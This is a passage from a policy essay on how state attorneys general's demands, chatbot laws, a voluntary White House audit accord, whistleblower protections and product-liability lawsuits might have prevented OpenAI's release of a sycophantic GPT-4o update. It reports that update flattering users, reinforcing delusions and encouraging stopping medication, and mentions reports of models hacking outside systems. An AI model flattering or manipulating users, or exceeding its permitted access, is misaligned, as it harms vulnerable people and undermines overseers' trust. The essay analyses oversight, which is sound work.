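The most detailed list of demands comes from a letter that 42 US state and territorial Attorneys General (2025) sent to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and nine other AI companies on 9 December 2025. The letter concerns "sycophantic and delusional" outputs and lists 16 changes for the companies to make. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), the companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit to them. Attorneys general enforce consumer-protection law, so they can sue a company whose product or advertising breaks it.

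The sixth demand reads, in full, "Separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety." The letter does not explain how. One way would be to have a group that never sees engagement data decide which candidates are acceptable, and let product managers choose among those. Under that arrangement, HH's high return rate could not have outweighed the testers' doubts.

This would have worked only if OpenAI had treated flattery as a safety matter. In April 2025 the company treated it as a matter of personality, and HH passed the safety checks. A separate safety group using the same tests would have approved it too. The attorneys general would close this gap by classifying sycophancy as a danger to the public. But return visits aren't revenue, and OpenAI regards them as a sign of usefulness. A company could therefore claim to obey the rule on revenue and still release whatever brings people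 back. An effective rule would have to name the engagement metrics it excludes.

The seventh demand may have been more useful in practice. It asks companies to name the executives responsible for sycophancy and for product releases, and to judge staff on safety outcomes as well as user growth or revenue. Georgetown Law's July 2025 brief listed who authorised the April update among the questions OpenAI had not answered. If the testers had known who was making the decision, they could have told that person directly that HH flattered people, and their warning would have been less likely to become vague as others passed it on.

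The letter has no legal force, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* points out, but it documents that the companies were warned. California and Texas did not sign it. Microsoft declined to comment when the letter became public, and none of the 13 companies appears to have publicly promised to separate the two kinds of decision.

### Tests and recalls

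The attorneys general also want companies to test for harmful sycophancy and publish the results before release. They want outside researchers to be able to evaluate a model before release and publish their findings without the company's approval.

These demands had the best chance of any in the letter of stopping HH's release. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and publishing its test results would have revealed that. Outside testers would have needed access to HH before the launch, which they did not have. But the letter asks for "reasonable and appropriate" tests and sets no passing score. If HH had scored somewhat worse than its predecessor, GG, OpenAI could have published the result and released HH anyway.

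The demand that companies recall a chatbot if they can't stem its dangerous outputs would have changed less, because OpenAI began withdrawing HH within four days without any such rule. A recall rule might have mattered more for GG, which OpenAI restored even though it was also sycophantic. A regulator could have asked the company to show that GG's flattery wasn't dangerous.

Another demand is that companies directly notify users exposed to harmful sycophantic outputs. Notification could not have prevented the release of HH, but it might have reduced the harm afterwards. Someone HH had encouraged to stop taking medication needed to know that the encouragement came from a fault, and might never have read a post on OpenAI's website.

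### Duties on design

Several governments regulate what chatbots may do to their users. The table compares four sets of rules.

| Rule | Products covered | Relevant duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's companion-chatbot law | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, except those with only a narrow purpose such as customer service | Disclose that the chatbot is an AI if users might think otherwise; have a protocol for suicidal users; remind known minors to take breaks | In force since January 2026 |
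| New York's AI-companion law | Systems designed to simulate a sustained, humanlike relationship | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services; remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human | In force since November 2025 |
| EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation | AI systems of any kind | Avoid purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | In force since February 2025 |
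| China's draft rules on humanlike AI | Services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally | Do not design services to replace social contact or create dependence; assess safety at launch and after major changes | Published for comment in December 2025 |

The two American laws came too late to apply to HH and would probably not have stopped it. ChatGPT arguably fits California's definition, since many people use it for company, but New York's applies less clearly to a general assistant. Neither law requires a sycophancy test or restricts the use of engagement data in a release decision, and HH could still have praised users' business plans while reminding them every three hours that it was an AI.

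California's legislators considered stricter wording in two bills. An earlier version of the companion-chatbot bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging greater engagement, but the legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill. A second bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably prioritize validating the child's beliefs over accuracy or safety, which comes close to a legal definition of sycophancy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, arguing that its broad restrictions might keep minors from using such products at all. His objection had some force, because almost any language model can foreseeably flatter someone.

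Other state laws also focus on children. The attorneys general cite a Maryland law that requires companies to assess how their online products affect children, and a Vermont law that creates a duty of care towards them. A developer could comply with both laws by making a separate version for minors and still release a flattering model to adults.

The EU's ban was the only one of the four that already applied when OpenAI released HH, though regulators could not impose fines under it until August 2025. It covers general chatbots, but a case against HH would have been difficult. Regulators would have had to show that HH used a manipulative technique, seriously distorted people's decisions, and caused or was likely to cause significant harm. OpenAI said it had not intended the flattery. Some conversations about medication or delusions might have met the standard for harm, but most of the exaggerated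 praise would not have.

China's draft came closest to regulating release decisions, because it would have required a new safety assessment after a major change to a service. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to assess in April 2025 whether HH was more likely than GG to make people dependent. But the company expected HH to be a fairly subtle update and might not have considered it a major change.

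### Outside auditors

The main US federal measure is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the pact formalises industry self-regulation and refers vaguely to future laws.

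Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four layers of control that each company accepted. The company must monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team must make sure the monitoring works. An independent auditor must also assess whether it works, and an independent committee of the board must receive the reports.

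The accord originally had no dates. In December the six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

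The accord does not clearly cover sycophancy. The companies promised to monitor "capabilities and alignment" in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and to prevent unintended hacking. A model that flatters people against its developer's instructions is misaligned in the ordinary sense, so a company could choose to monitor sycophancy too. But all the accord's examples concern other kinds of danger, and a company that left sycophancy out could reasonably say it had kept its promise.

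Under the accord, auditors also need only check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". An auditor checking OpenAI in April 2025 might well have concluded that they were, because the company had run its planned tests, HH had passed them, and the people in charge had weighed the testers' doubts as the procedure allowed. The fault was in the procedure, which had no test for sycophancy. The auditor would have found this fault only by checking whether the controls were adequate.

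This kind of limited audit could achieve more now, because OpenAI promised in May 2025 to block launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good. An auditor could find out who received each concern a tester raised and check what that person did about it. At GPT-4o's pace of about five major updates a year, the auditor could examine every release instead of a sample.

The attorneys general want state and federal regulators to be able to review the audits, whereas under the accord the audit reports go to the company's own board. They also wrote to companies that did not sign the accord, including Character Technologies and the makers of Replika and Nomi, whose products are designed for companionship.

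### Staff who raise warnings

Testers may keep quiet if they fear for their jobs. The attorneys general therefore asked companies to give employees and contractors a way to report concerns about sycophancy, including anonymously, and to protect those who use it. Covering contractors matters because companies also rely on outside clinicians and paid annotators, who may notice a fault but have little job security.

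Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has prohibited large developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But flattery that harms people one at a time in separate conversations would not qualify as a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of particular kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

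California's general whistleblower law might also cover a tester, since it protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of the law. If a company advertised a model as safe for people in distress while its testers had evidence that it wasn't, reporting this might qualify as reporting false advertising. A tester who only thought the new model was too effusive would have a much weaker claim.

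Protection from dismissal would probably not have stopped HH's release. There are no reports that OpenAI threatened the members of Model Behavior who discussed HH's sycophancy, and they were able to create a Slack channel about it, but they couldn't make anyone act. In such a case, a protected channel for raising concerns helps only if it reaches someone who can delay the launch, such as the named executive or board committee in the other proposals.

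Letting staff report concerns to a regulator could help more when managers ignore warnings over a longer period. Basu notes that the New York Times reported, on the day of the accord, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Staff with that much time could have gone to a regulator. HH's testers probably had days or weeks, which is too little time for a regulator to investigate.

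### The lawsuits

People who say that ChatGPT harmed them or their relatives have asked courts to judge OpenAI's decisions after the fact. In February 2026 a California judge coordinated 12 such cases in San Francisco as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. One judge manages coordinated cases together before trial, but each remains a separate claim. The cases arise from GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. California Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists the suit over the death of Adam Raine, the California teenager, among them.

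The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous because it reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). Their lawyers are applying product-liability law, which courts developed for products such as cars and drugs, to a chatbot whose answers vary from user to user.

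Eight state attorneys general, five of whom had signed the December letter, sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependence. In their complaints, the states allege that several whistleblowers had given the company reason to know of the dangers. California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of creating a public nuisance (KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)).

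Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a private suit that similarly accuses OpenAI of putting engagement before safety. According to the suit, ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan his murder.

OpenAI's defences differ from case to case. In its answer to the Raine family, it argued that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. In a case about a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow has told a federal court that free speech rights do not shield OpenAI from a claim over the shooting (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

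The argument that OpenAI could not have known is more convincing for a user's crime than for a fault in the model. Testers could not have predicted which user would commit a shooting, but they could have predicted that a model that agrees with everyone would also agree with paranoid or suicidal users.

Most of the rulings so far have been procedural. When the judge granted coordination, the cases went on hold until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). OpenAI failed to halt a separate suit by the family of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Neither ruling decided whether OpenAI was at fault.

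An earlier case against Character Technologies went slightly further. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself to sue the company, and declined at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury considered how the company had designed or released its product.

Lawsuits could not have directly stopped the release of HH, because they come after the harm. They could have influenced the decision only if OpenAI had expected to pay damages for a bad release. The first of the coordinated cases came months later, so the company may have thought that risk remote at the time, though it has much more reason to consider it now.

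### When a warning becomes evidence

A tester's written warning could be important evidence in such a case. Before a trial, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents, which may include Slack messages and test reports. Plaintiffs could use a message such as "this version flatters delusional users" to show that the company knew of the fault. The rule against hearsay excludes many statements made outside court, but it would not exclude this message, because the plaintiffs would be offering it to prove that the company received a warning, whether or not the warning was correct.

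Knowledge affects whether a company was negligent. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula, under which a company is negligent if it omits a precaution and

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. A warning raises P. In the earlier invented example, a week's investigation of a popular candidate was worth the delay without an objection only if a faulty release would cost about 2.8 times what a sound one would gain. With an objection, the figure fell to 0.4. A company that went ahead without investigating would therefore find its decision harder to defend once somebody had objected.

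It also matters who read the warning. In California, a jury can award punitive damages against a company for conscious disregard of people's safety, but generally only if an officer, director or managing agent knew of the danger or approved the conduct. A complaint posted only in a testers' Slack channel would be weaker evidence than one sent to the head of ChatGPT. The rule gives executives a reason not to want to hear about problems, which is another argument for naming someone whose job is to receive warnings.

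Companies may respond to outside oversight by discouraging staff from writing things down. Lawyers might tell testers to raise doubts only by phone, or to use vague words such as "off". The attorneys general have already used OpenAI's candour about HH against it, relying on its May 2025 account to explain how thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cause sycophancy and why that is dangerous. A company that saw this might publish less after its next mistake.

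Whether liability does more harm than good depends on how it changes both the writing of warnings and the response to them. In the earlier example, users favoured 80 faulty candidates, and experts objected to 48 of these. An investigation found 90% of the faults, or about 43. If testers write down a share w of their objections and the company investigates a share a of the written ones, then

faulty versions released = 80 − 43wa.

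Suppose that without liability, testers write down every objection but the company investigates only a quarter of them, and so releases about 69 faulty versions. If fear of lawsuits halves the number of written objections but leads the company to investigate 80% of those that remain, it releases about 63, so liability helps slightly despite the lost warnings. If the company investigates only 40% of the remaining objections, it releases 71, and liability makes things worse.

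Several things limit the danger. Courts can hold a company responsible for what it should have known, so a lack of records is not a complete defence. A written warning can also help the company if later records show that it investigated and found nothing. Legislators could protect the person who wrote the warning without hiding the warning from courts. Similarly, pilots in the United States who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty.

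### Objections to outside oversight

Outside oversight would be a modest expense for the largest developers. Comparing how two versions of a model respond to bad business plans takes a few hundred answers, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can pay people to read them. A small company might struggle to pay for an auditor and a panel of clinicians for every update. Regulators could reserve the more expensive duties for products with many users, although this could exempt some small companion apps whose users may be unusually vulnerable.

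Delay has drawbacks for users too, especially if the version in use is worse than the new one, as clinicians judged GPT-4o to be when GPT-5 replaced it. Short reviews that begin only when an expert objects or a test score falls would delay fewer good updates than requiring a licence for every release.

Some critics object to officials judging a chatbot's tone, because a government that can punish excessive agreement could also press companies to make their models agree with its own opinions. In the United States, it might also face a free-speech challenge. This is a good reason not to let regulators decide how warm a chatbot should be. They could instead require a company to publish its own standard, test each version against it and explain any exception. OpenAI would have failed such a requirement in April 2025, since HH broke the company's own rule against sycophancy. A company could respond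 by weakening its standard, but it would have to do so publicly.

The attorneys general can also be criticized for being vague. They define a "delusional output" as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, including outputs that make the chatbot seem human. Read literally, this covers every factual error and perhaps a chatbot saying "I'm glad to hear it". No developer could promise to prevent all of these. A narrower rule could specify a test, such as measuring how often a model points out a serious flaw in a plan that the user is proud of, and require the company to decide, before seeing the results, how large a decline it would accept.

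States may also impose different rules. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that industry supporters say 50 sets of regulations would hobble American companies competing with foreign rivals. Two days after the attorneys general sent their letter, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The objection is reasonable where rules conflict, but most of the letter's demands don't depend on where a user lives, so a company that tested an update for sycophancy before releasing it in Ohio would not need to repeat the test for Oregon.
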